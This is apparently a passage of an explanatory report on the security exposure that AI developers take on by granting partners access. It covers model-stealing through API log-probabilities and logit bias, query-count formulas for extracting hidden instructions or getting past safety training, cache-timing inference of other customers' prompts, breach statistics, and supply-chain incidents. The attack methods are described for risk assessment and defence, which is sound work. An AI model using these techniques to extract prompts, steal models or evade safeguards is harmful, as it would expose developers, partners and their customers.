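Row B is not a multiple of row A, so the two are independent. Row C is B − A, and row D is 0.4 × A + 0.2 × B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it contains. Here it stays at 2 however many prompts the customer adds, so the customer learns that the hidden dimension is 2.

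Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Because computers round their numbers, rows that should be exact mixtures are slightly off, so the researchers looked for the point where additional dimensions suddenly contribute almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, they estimated 2,047.

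Commercial APIs did not return all the scores, but OpenAI's returned the top five log-probabilities and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. By combining the two features over many queries, the researchers could reconstruct the missing scores. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models and got the hidden dimension of each exactly right. They spent $1 to find that it was 1,024 for a small model called ada, and $2 to find that it was 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered the whole last layer of both models for under $20 in total, though the recovered numbers were scrambled by an unknown linear transformation. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they paid $200 and $800 to find the hidden dimension alone, and estimated that recovering the last layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

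OpenAI asked one research team not to publish its GPT-3.5 figures. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness, and in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* they estimated the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000. Withholding the figure did little to protect it, because anyone with an ordinary account could work it out.

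OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defenses, including refusing requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper. They also found versions of the attack that needed no log-probabilities but cost more. The experiments date from early 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. A competitor could use the hidden dimension to estimate a model's overall size, but the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the layers beneath it.

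Later theory suggests that scores contain more structure than the last layer alone explains. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) considers a matrix with a row for each opening passage and columns for possible continuations. For real models, this matrix is close to low rank, meaning that a fairly small number of independent rows nearly determines all the rest. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property by querying its scores. This result is theoretical, and nobody has used it to copy a commercial model. The number of scores the API returns also matters. In the *Sequences of Logits* setting, a query returns a score for every token, whereas common APIs return probabilities for at most 20 tokens, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability*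 (2026), though evaluators sometimes have good reasons to want more.

### How many queries does it take?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for how quickly any kind of answer gives a secret away. They start with a target, which is whatever the attacker wants to find out. Each answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the target by some average amount, *I*, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong, the number of queries *N* grows as

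N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

Suppose a key holder wants to settle a question about a model and accepts a 1% chance of error. If each text answer leaks 0.01 bits of relevant information, this takes about 660 queries, since log₂(100) is about 6.6. If the API also returns probabilities and the leak rises to 0.1 bits, about 66 queries are enough. Reducing the chance of error to 0.1% raises the number of queries by only half, to about 1,000 without probabilities or 100 with them. The amount each answer leaks therefore affects the number of queries much more than how certain the key holder wants to be.

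Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven models with three kinds of attack: recovering a model's hidden instructions, getting past its safety training, and recovering articles it had been made to forget. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the model's text, about 100 when they also saw the scores, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. The number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the leak, but only when attackers adjusted each query in light of earlier answers. Those who just reworded the same request needed far more queries and gained little from the extra information.

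The formula assumes that the leak per answer is known and stays constant. Kaneko and Baldwin had to estimate the leak, using methods designed to err on the low side. A developer that uses the formula to set a partner's query limit could therefore set it too high, because too low an estimate of the leak gives too high a number of safe queries.

The result is also not a strict minimum, although Kaneko and Baldwin present it as one. If the target is a yes or no and a single answer settles it, that answer leaks one bit. The formula then gives about seven queries for a 1% error, when one is enough. It works better as a scaling rule for cases where each answer is a weak or noisy clue and the attacker has to collect many of them.

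Distillation doesn't fit the formula well, because a distiller isn't trying to identify one hidden fact and the attack has no single moment of success. None of the three tests involved distillation. Kaneko and Baldwin give a version of the formula for longer secrets, in which the number of queries grows with the length of the secret. In an invented example, a model with 10 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each contains 80 billion bits. If an answer could reveal at most 10,000 of them, an exact copy would take at least 8 million answers. But a distiller doesn't need an exact copy and usually starts from a decent model. The team in Shanghai built its training set from about 5,000 answers. A limit on bits per query could make exact copying impractical and still leave a rival with plenty of useful training data.

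### Training data, shared caches and fine-tuning

Models memorise some passages from their training data and can repeat them word for word. To measure this, researchers often gave a model the start of a passage, had it choose the most likely token at each step, and checked whether the result matched the original. This test misses some memorised text because models usually choose tokens partly at random when answering customers, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

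*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a better measure, the probability that the model produces the exact passage. This is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the text before it. In one example, the older test would have found nothing because the most likely continuation didn't match the passage, but the model had a 14.3% chance of producing it on each try. Someone who tried 20 times would have about a 95% chance of getting the passage at least once (1 − (1 − 0.143)^20).

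The attacker in this example needs to know how the passage begins, which limits what a stranger can get. But a partner may well know the format of a contract or support message that the developer used for training. Cursor's traces show that training data can contain working credentials, so a model that had memorised one could in principle reveal it to someone with no access to the traces. *Beyond Indistinguishability* describes a way to measure this risk. The developer specifies the content it wants to protect, then checks whether the model produces it, using the same probabilities and settings that API customers get. A developer could run this check before giving a partner access.

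The time a reply takes can also reveal information. To save computing power, a provider may cache its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the second reply start sooner. If several customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess at how another's prompt begins and learn from a fast reply that the guess was probably right. If a partner's prompts all begin with the same confidential instructions, a stranger can use this method to confirm what those instructions contain. The provider can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, but it then has to repeat some work.

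Research on extraction often leaves out timing. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assumed that their attacker learned nothing from it, so their cost estimates could be too high for an attacker who also measured delays. Kaneko and Baldwin list delays among the signals that can speed up attacks.

A key that permits fine-tuning carries a different risk, because further training can weaken the model's built-in safeguards, sometimes even when the training examples look harmless.

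## How much risk does one more partner add?

A developer with a hundred partners may reasonably wonder whether the next one matters. To find out, it has to estimate the exposure that the new grant of access creates and see how this combines with the risk it already carries. It can do so in five steps:

1. List everything the grant lets the partner reach, including stored data.
2. Trace where a thief could go from there with further credentials, to find the blast radius.
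3. Estimate the chance that somebody abuses the access within a year.
4. Estimate the loss if that happens.
5. Compare the resulting exposure with the benefit of the partnership and with the risk from existing partners.

A spreadsheet is enough for a few dozen partners. The listing and tracing may be more useful than the arithmetic, since they can reveal access that nobody meant to grant.

### What does the grant reach?

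The people who manage an access key may be wrong about its scope. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials that website owners had left in public view, describes a developer of radio-transmitter firmware that many drone and toy makers use. The developer's key to GitHub, a service that stores source code, had leaked. The developer first told the researchers that the key could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access. Testing what a key can open is therefore safer than relying on anyone's memory of how they set it up.

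To rank the items on the list, a developer could borrow from the formal measure of attack surface, best known from Manadhata and Wing's *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, set out the method. They count three kinds of resource that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out of it:

- methods, the parts of a program that take in data from outside (entry points) or send it out (exit points), such as a function that writes to a log file;
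- channels, the connections through which outsiders reach the program;
- untrusted data items, such as files and cookies, which both the program and an outsider can use.

A simple count would treat a harmless function and a powerful one alike. The researchers therefore score each resource by its damage potential, meaning the harm an attacker could do with it, and divide this by the effort of getting the access rights needed to use it. They then add up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data items:

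attack surface = (Σ damage/effort for methods, Σ damage/effort for channels, Σ damage/effort for data items)

Suppose a partner's key gives access to two methods, one that queries a model (damage 2) and one that reads stored files (damage 6), and obtaining the key takes an effort of 2. With these invented scores, the total for methods is 2/2 + 6/2 = 4. If the developer accepts the key only from the partner's own network, and this doubles the effort, the total falls to 2. Removing the file-reading method instead would reduce the total to 1.

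Manadhata and colleagues tried the method on two email servers and two file-transfer servers. They checked its steps by surveying 20 expert system administrators and analysing two years of Microsoft security bulletins. They intended it for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of the same program, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The scores cover technical harm but not financial harm. They also don't account for code quality, the attacker's resources, or side channels such as reply times that can reveal another customer's prompt.

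The metric has two more gaps that matter for AI partners. It rates a stored file by its type and access rights, so a folder of traces gets the same score whether or not one of them contains a password. It would also probably give a low damage score to a method that returns a model's answers, because the method runs with few privileges, even though a rival could use it to collect millions of answers for distillation. A developer can use the metric to compare two ways of setting up the same grant, but not to estimate how much it could lose.

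### Where could a thief go next?

The blast radius is easier to trace as a graph. Each point is a system or credential, and an arrow from one to another means that someone who controls the first can get into the second. The route from Fireworks through Cursor's traces to its extension marketplace is one such graph. The assessor labels each arrow with the chance that the step works, then multiplies the chances along a route.

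In the earlier invented example, the key that Alder gave Brook led, through a password in a folder of sample sessions, to Alder's help desk and its customers' passwords. Alder's estimate of a $5 million loss might break down like this:

| What the thief reaches | Chance, given the stolen key | Loss if reached | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models (fraudulent charges) | 100% | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
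| Folder of sample sessions | 100% | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Help desk | 50% | $4 million | $2 million |
| Customers' accounts | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Total | | | $5 million |

The 20% is the 50% chance that the help-desk password still works, multiplied by the 40% chance that a customer's password found there works too. Only $1 million of the expected loss comes from things within the key's scope, so an assessor who looked only at the scope would have missed four-fifths of the total. If Alder removed the passwords from the folder, the expected loss from a stolen key would fall to $1 million. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, that would lower the expected yearly loss from $100,000 to $20,000, and Brook could still use the sessions.

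*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) reduces such a graph to one number. It builds a table of the chance that an attacker who starts at any one point reaches each of the others, then averages the whole table. In the Alder graph, which has five points including the key itself, this average is 35%. But a thief who starts with Brook's key reaches 3.7 of the five points on average, or 74%. The overall average is useful for a company's own network, where an attack might start anywhere. To decide about one partner, the developer needs the row of the table for attacks that start at that partner.

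*Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) instead measures how widely one account's permissions to read and write data spread across a customer's part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The measure includes permissions that the account inherits from groups, which are easy to overlook. Because it works from formal permissions, it would miss a password left in a folder.

The amount that one compromised credential exposes varies widely. *Keys on Doormats* traced 119 working GitHub keys to 9,720 repositories (stores of code), an average of about 82 per key. Some keys opened nothing, while one opened 3,496 repositories. A developer that applied the average to every partner would overestimate the exposure from most of them and badly underestimate the largest.

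### Do smaller firms suffer more breaches?

Most of the data suggest that intruders get into large firms more often than small ones, even though small firms have fewer security staff. Coalition (2026), an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, reports that claims are about five times as frequent at firms with revenue above $100 million as at smaller ones. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives the rates behind that comparison. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which analyses publicly reported incidents, also found that the risk rises with revenue, as did an earlier Cyentia study covered by Claims Journal (2020). The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which relies on businesses' own answers, found the same pattern.

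| Source | What it counts in a year | Smaller firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's figures in Risk & Insurance | Insurance claims | 1.21% (revenue under $25 million) | 5.72% (over $100 million) |
| Cyentia's 2020 figures in Claims Journal | Incidents that caused a loss | 2% (under $1 billion) | About 25% (the 1,000 largest US firms) |
| Cyentia Institute | Reported incidents, relative to the median organisation | 0.60 times (under $10 million) | 3.46 times (over $100 billion) |
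| UK government | Cyber crimes that firms noticed | 17% (micro businesses) | 48% (large businesses) |

Claims on American policies in Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) show the same pattern. But the gap may be narrowing. Cyentia found that the chance for firms with revenue under $100 million had more than doubled since 2008, while the chance for the very largest firms had fallen (the study gives both a third and a half as the size of the drop).

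The rates range from about 1% to nearly 50% because the sources count different things. Most of the British crimes were phishing (deceptive messages), and only 3% of businesses suffered any other kind. Cyentia puts the yearly chance of an incident at 9.3% for a typical organisation, which implies 5% to 6% for one with revenue under $10 million. To be cautious, Cyentia included only organisations already in its incident database, so the calculation leaves out every firm with no recorded incident. Insurers' rates are easier to interpret because insurers know how many policyholders had no claim, but firms may not claim for small incidents and can't claim for ones they never notice.

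The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with 81% of small businesses saying they had a security or data breach in the past year. The figure comes from an online survey of 662 small-business owners and executives. The survey included no large firms, so it doesn't show that small ones fare worse.

Large firms have more worth stealing and more staff to notice a theft, so the table doesn't show that small firms have better security. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on measuring cyber risk, shows that simple comparisons can make security spending look harmful because they ignore how much threat each firm faces. The US Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) separates exposure to attack from a combined score that also reflects a firm's defences. Exposure rises with revenue, but the combined scores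 are weakest for firms with revenue between $1 million and $10 million, a range that probably includes many young AI companies. These scores come from a commercial model, not from observed breaches.

A small labelling firm that holds the training guidelines of three leading developers is a much more attractive target than most companies its size, so its yearly chance of a breach is probably above the usual rate for small firms. None of these sources shows by how much. The 2% in the Alder example is Cyentia's 2020 figure for firms with revenue under $1 billion, and it lies between Coalition's two rates. It is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary application builder but may be too low for a firm that holds secrets from several developers.

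The number of partners can also matter more than their size. At Coalition's rates, five small firms together have about a 5.9% chance of at least one claim in a year, roughly the same as one large firm, and ten small firms have an 11.5% chance. A developer that splits a job among ten small suppliers may therefore have more breaches than one that hires a single large company, although each breach should expose less.

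These rates mainly reflect attacks on a firm. They miss partners that secretly distil a model, because those partners don't file insurance claims, and exposed keys that nobody has used yet, because those don't count as incidents. *Keys on Doormats* found 1,748 working credentials on public websites, including 181 for OpenAI, and estimated that exposed credentials stay public for an average of 12 months. A developer should raise its estimate of the yearly chance to allow for carelessness and dishonesty, but it has little data to show by how much.

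### What would a breach cost?

Losses from cyber incidents are very uneven too. For incidents between 2015 and 2024, Cyentia found a median loss of $603,000, a mean of about $14 million, and a 95th percentile of $32 million, which only one incident in 20 exceeds. Exposure depends on the mean, because a few huge losses account for much of the total. At a 2% yearly chance of an incident, exposure is $280,000 using the mean but about $12,000 using the median, so an assessor who relies on the typical loss can underestimate exposure by a factor of more than 20.

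The average also depends heavily on who collects the data. Coalition's average claim in 2025 was $116,000. In the British survey, the median cost of a firm's most disruptive incident was zero. When Cyentia used a service that finds incidents through news coverage, the median loss rose to $28.5 million because the press mostly covers large breaches.

All these figures describe losses to the firm that suffered the incident. When a partner is the victim, the developer's own loss may be much larger or smaller, so the developer has to build its estimate from the items on its own graph. Fraudulent charges are fairly easy to estimate if the account has a spending limit, but the loss of a training method is much harder. The developer could ask what the method cost to develop and how long a lead over rivals it provides, but two sensible people could easily give answers that differ by a factor of ten.

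Some of the loss also falls on other people. The programmers who installed the altered Claude Code extension had no part in Cursor's decision to give Fireworks a key. If a developer counts only its own losses, it will grant some partners access even when doing so does more harm than good overall.

### The hundred-and-first partner

Suppose that each partner has a 2% yearly chance of compromise and that the compromises are independent, meaning that one makes no other more or less likely. A single partner stays safe for the year with probability 0.98. The chance that all *n* partners stay safe is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one compromise is

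1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each partner independently has a 2% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 33% with 20 partners and 87% with 100. A 101st partner changes the outcome only if the other 100 all stay safe, so it adds 0.02 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.27 percentage points, to that chance.

These numbers support the argument that one more partner hardly matters only if the partners can reach the same information. If all of them hold the same confidential document, and its leak would cost $5 million once, however many partners leaked it, the 101st partner adds about $13,000 a year to the expected loss. If each partner instead holds a different document worth $5 million, the 101st adds 2% of $5 million, or $100,000 a year, the same as the first partner did.

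Most grants are a mixture. If *p* is the yearly chance of compromise, *S* the loss from assets that all *n* existing partners already hold, and *U* the loss from assets that only the new partner would reach, then

added exposure = *p* × *U* + *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ × *S*

Suppose Alder already shares a folder with 100 partners and gives a 101st access to it, along with a new key. Fraudulent charges on the key (*U*) could reach $0.2 million, and the losses from a leak of the folder (*S*) come to $4.8 million. The new partner adds $4,000 a year in expected losses for the key and about $12,700 for the folder, or roughly $17,000. If the folder were also counted as newly shared, the estimate would be $100,000.

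Even for a shared asset, the argument has two problems. First, it assumes that a second leak does no further harm. That may be true of a document posted publicly, but a training method that has leaked to one rival can still leak to another. Second, the 101st partner adds little risk only because the other hundred have already been approved. A manager who reviews partners one at a time could use the same reasoning to keep them all, since removing any one of them lowers the chance of a leak by only 0.27 percentage points. Yet removing 80 of them would cut it from 87% to 33%.

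The argument is even weaker for a new secret. If a developer gives 50 organisations access to an unreleased model for two months, the chance of at least one compromise in that time is about 15% at the same yearly rate. A 51st organisation would add 0.28 percentage points to that chance, compared with 0.34 if it were the only one, so the other 50 reduce its contribution by only about a sixth.

### What if partners share a supplier?

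Partners often rely on the same cloud companies and free software, so their compromises may not be independent. Suppose again that 100 partners each still have a 2% chance of compromise, but about half of that risk comes from one supplier they all use. The supplier has a 1% chance of a breach in any year, and a breach compromises all 100 partners at once.

| | Independent partners | Partners with a shared supplier |
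|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance for each partner | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of compromises a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 87% | 64% |
| Chance of all 100 in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |

If each partner holds a different asset worth $5 million, the average loss is $10 million a year whether the partners are independent or share a supplier. With independent partners, seven or more compromises, costing at least $35 million, would happen in fewer than one year in 200. With the shared supplier, the developer loses $500 million in one year out of a hundred, which it might not survive even if it could absorb the average loss.

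If all the partners hold the same asset, though, the shared supplier helps, because the chance of any leak falls from 87% to 64%. The developer therefore has most reason to ask about common suppliers when its partners hold different assets. Then, a new partner that uses the common supplier adds $5 million to the loss in the worst year, while an equally risky partner that doesn't use it adds nothing to the loss from a breach of the supplier.

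The LiteLLM attack affected thousands of companies through a common supplier, one free library. *Keys on Doormats* describes another common supplier, a company serving a national banking network, which had left GitHub credentials in a public file. Those credentials gave full access to the software of the country's major banks. Partners may not know they depend on such suppliers. In the British survey, only 15% of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 6% looked at the wider supply chain.

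Nobody has good figures for how strongly such risks are correlated. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, argued that the correlation varies by type of incident. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) draws on their work to assume that failures at different cloud providers are either uncorrelated or positively correlated, since a negative correlation would be hard to justify. It uses plausible values for the strength of the correlation because historical data on cloud failures are scarce. Insurers often model the problem with common risk factors, which *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes as random quantities to which all risks are jointly exposed. The shared supplier in the table is a simple example of such a factor. But *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) found large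 uncertainty in models of how losses depend on one another, even with three decades of American loss data. A developer will probably learn more by listing the suppliers its partners share than by trying to estimate a correlation.

### Deciding with rough numbers

A single figure for exposure looks more precise than it is when the inputs are this weak. Estimates of worldwide cybercrime damages have the same problem. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) puts the yearly total at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A developer can also give an interval with its own estimates.

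Suppose Alder is 90% sure that the yearly chance of compromise is between 1% and 6%, and 90% sure that the loss would be between $1 million and $20 million. Multiplying the two low figures gives an exposure of $10,000, and the two high figures give $1.2 million. Both results are unlikely because each requires two unusual values at once. Assume instead that the chance and the loss are unrelated and that each follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that are mostly modest but occasionally very large. The 90% interval for the exposure is then about $19,000 to $630,000, with a median of $110,000 and a mean of about $190,000.

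If the partnership brings in $150,000 a year, Alder would approve it based on the median exposure but reject it based on the mean. The mean is the right one to use because exposure is an expected loss. But Alder partly guessed the ranges behind both figures, so neither result deserves much confidence.

Alder can also calculate the break-even chance of compromise, above which the grant stops being worthwhile, by dividing the yearly benefit by the loss. With a benefit of $150,000 and a loss of $5 million, it is 3%. That falls between Coalition's rates for small and large firms, so Alder can't settle the matter from the breach data. Removing the passwords from the folder cuts the loss to $1 million and raises the break-even chance to 15%. That is well above Coalition's rates and Cyentia's 9.3%, so Alder could reasonably approve the grant without knowing how good Brook's security is.

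Break-even chances work less well for partners whose benefit is hard to price, such as an evaluator who might find a dangerous flaw before release. They also don't show how bad the worst year could be, so a developer needs a separate limit on how much it could lose through any one supplier. The developer needs to update both figures when a partner changes its hosting firm or someone adds a dataset to a shared folder, since either change can alter who can reach what, even if no one issues a new key.

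## Is the attack surface of a large AI ecosystem underestimated, and if so why?

An estimate of exposure covers only the partners and systems that the assessor knows about. Security firms often argue that large organisations overlook many of theirs and so underestimate their attack surface. A direct test would compare the number of entry points a developer thinks it has with the actual number, but developers don't publish these figures. The available evidence is indirect and consists of breach statistics, counts of leaked keys, and a few cases in which somebody reached a developer's data through a supplier that had little to do with AI.

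### What counts as a third-party breach?

The telecoms company Verizon, which also sells security services, publishes a yearly analysis of breaches reported to it by investigators, police forces, insurers and others. The share of these breaches involving a third party has more than tripled across three reports.

| Report | Period covered | Confirmed breaches | Share involving a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
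| 2024 | November 2022 to October 2023 | 10,626 | 15% |
| 2025 | November 2023 to October 2024 | 12,195 | 30% |
| 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 | More than 22,000 | 48% |

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* introduced the measure and gave the term "third party" its "broadest possible interpretation". The category includes attacks that come in through a business partner, such as the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, which began at its heating and air-conditioning contractor. It also includes thefts from a company that stores the victim's data, malicious updates sent through a hijacked software maker, and any breach in which the attacker exploits a flaw in another company's software. Verizon concedes that including this last group is controversial, but reasons that customers choose their software and could pick makers with better security records. But under this rule,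 a breach can count as third-party even if the victim left a security update uninstalled for months.

The definition does not seem to have widened since. The 2024 report also applied it to the previous year, which gave 9%, and Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes the head of the research, Alex Pinto, as saying that the 30% still included software vulnerabilities. However, because the definition includes these vulnerabilities, the share rises whenever attackers exploit more of them, and they have been doing so. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, notes that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 20% of breaches in the 2025 report and 31% in the 2026 report.

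If all those flaws were in other companies' software, they could explain about 11 of the 18 percentage points by which the third-party share rose between the two reports. Subtracting them from the third-party share leaves roughly 10% of breaches in the first report and 17% in the second. The calculation is rough, partly because the figures for how attackers got in exclude breaches caused by errors or by insiders' misuse. It suggests that breaches through partners in the ordinary sense became more common but make up far less than 48% of the total.

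Changes in the data may explain some of the rest. The number of breaches nearly doubled between the last two reports, and Verizon acknowledges that the organisations contributing data change over time. A single campaign against one supplier's customers can also add many breaches to the count. For example, attackers affected more than 160 large organisations through the data-storage company Snowflake, according to PYMNTS's *30% of Data Breaches Involve Victims' Third-Party Suppliers and Vendors*.

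The share also varies by industry. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports 61% in manufacturing and 32% in healthcare, so the overall 48% is a poor guide to what an AI developer should expect. A rising share also doesn't show that anyone underestimated the risk, since companies may have expected it to rise.

### How many AI keys leak?

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, counted about 29 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 1.2 million of them were for AI services, 81% more than the year before. Much of that increase may come from more people using AI services. If the number of keys in use also grew by 81%, each key was no more likely to leak than before. The attack surface still grew, because it depends on the total number of exposed keys.

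In November 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz reported verified leaks of secrets on GitHub at 65% of the firms on the *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI companies. Its search included places a company would miss if it checked only its official pages, such as deleted copies of code and employees' personal projects. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply.

Wiz also sells security products, and both firms benefit if customers find these numbers alarming. The counts are still useful, because the company concerned can check whether a working key is publicly exposed. They are a much weaker guide to the possible damage, which varies widely from key to key.

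### Ways in through ordinary business software

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, tested Anthropic's defences under Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post had reviewed. According to the draft, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, by exploiting flaws in business software made by other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic's Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) adds that some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

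Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts at customers and partners and some basic account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the researchers' access the same day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Anthropic disabled the affected software until its makers confirmed they had fixed it, and that Anthropic has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

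Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral has a commercial interest in a dramatic result, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But Alex Stamos, head of security at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and considered the problem significant. According to 凤凰网, he said that every company struggles with outside applications connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

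The 12 hours are an incomplete measure of how hard Anthropic was to break into, because they leave out several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent trying and failing to attack Anthropic's own software. The test is more informative about suppliers, since the team that failed to get in directly succeeded through ordinary business tools. Anthropic must have known that it used these tools, so if it underestimated anything, it was probably how much an intruder could reach through them.

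AI agents may also be making older estimates obsolete. Developers could once hope that few attackers would bother to examine every sales or payroll tool they used, but agents make that search much easier. The attacks need not be new. Munera describes an analysis of 793 people Anthropic caught misusing Claude, who typically sought help with about 15 attack techniques. According to Verizon, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware activity it observed involved rare techniques. Flaws in ordinary software suit this kind of help because attackers already know how to exploit them.

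A year before the Cathedral test, OpenAI lost customer data through Mixpanel, an analytics company that tracked how visitors used the website where OpenAI's customers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied a dataset from its systems, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI the affected data. OpenAI told customers the next day. The data included the names and email addresses on API accounts, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI said no chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details had leaked, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

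Mixpanel had no access to OpenAI's models, so a list of AI partners would probably have left it out. The data stolen from Mixpanel was fairly ordinary, but it showed who held OpenAI API accounts. A thief could use it to send those customers convincing fake messages and get their API keys, and OpenAI warned them to watch for such messages.

### Why would a developer miss so much?

Companies often list their suppliers from contracts and invoices, which may not include free services that staff sign up for themselves. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their work devices, and that 67% of users access AI services on those devices through non-company accounts. Employees submitted source code to outside AI tools more often than any other kind of data. Munera reports that in the average company, more than 15% of users had installed an AI browser extension without authorisation.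 Such an extension may read the internal pages an employee visits, even though the company never decided to give its maker access.

A developer can estimate how many suppliers its inventory misses with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose finance records list 80 outside organisations that handle the developer's data. A separate search of network logs finds 60, of which 40 are also in the finance records. The finance records therefore contain two-thirds of the organisations found in the logs. If they contain the same proportion of all such organisations, the total is

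80 × 60 / 40 = 120

Together, the two lists name 100 organisations, so about 20 of the estimated 120 are on neither. The method assumes that being on one list makes an organisation no more or less likely to be on the other. But both lists may miss the same obscure services, in which case the true total is higher than 120.

Even a complete list of suppliers can leave out the connections between them. In 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a sales tool made by Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and the tokens let it act there on their behalf. The attackers used the tokens to copy data directly from Salesforce, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler were among the victims. A customer might have listed both products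 and judged each one safe without considering what Drift could access in Salesforce.

Fourth parties are even harder to count. The group that poisoned the LiteLLM library also tampered with code behind Trivy and Checkmarx, according to Expert Insights. Both are used for security testing, so software that a partner installed to make itself safer could have exposed its keys. The group later used a poisoned extension to get into a GitHub employee's computer and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories. To count its fourth parties, a developer would have to ask its partners which tools they used to build their software, and many could not give a full answer.

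Access also accumulates when nobody removes it. The number of live access grants is roughly the number issued each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. Suppose a developer issues 40 grants a year for projects that each take six months. If it revokes every grant on time, about 20 are live. If each grant stays open for three years instead, the number eventually reaches 120, although only 20 projects are running. A manager who estimates access by counting active projects would miss 100 of the 120 grants.

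There is evidence that companies are slow to close access even when it is plainly unsafe. Security Management reports that the median time to deal with a secret leaked on GitHub was 94 days. Verizon found in its 2026 data that third parties took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions on their cloud accounts. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that about two-thirds still worked in early 2026.

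When rival developers share a supplier, each may underestimate how attractive the supplier is to a thief. Mercor and Fireworks both held data from several AI companies, and one testing firm served three leading developers. If a supplier holds secrets from four developers and a buyer would pay $1 million for each set, a thief could earn $4 million from one break-in. Each developer is likely to consider only its own $1 million when it estimates how hard attackers will try. It may also demand too little security from the supplier, because the other three would share the benefit of any security it paid for. A supplier with four large clients can probably afford better security than one with a single client, which offsets some of this risk, but it may not spend the money that way.

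Risk reviews often consider one grant at a time. Suppose a developer approves any grant whose exposure is below $20,000 a year. After 100 approvals, its total exposure could be almost $2 million a year without anyone having had to approve that total. Separate reviews also miss combinations. A hundred grants form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Most are harmless, but a few may resemble Drift and Salesforce. Kiteworks' *60% Third-Party Breach Surge Demands Control Plane* similarly points out that a growing number of breaches combine two or three kinds of third-party failure. Kiteworks sells a product meant to solve this problem, but Munera draws the same lesson from the Drift case. Nobody can review thousands of pairs by hand, so a developer would have to look for the few in which one partner holds something that gives access to another's systems.

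### Do people misjudge many small chances?

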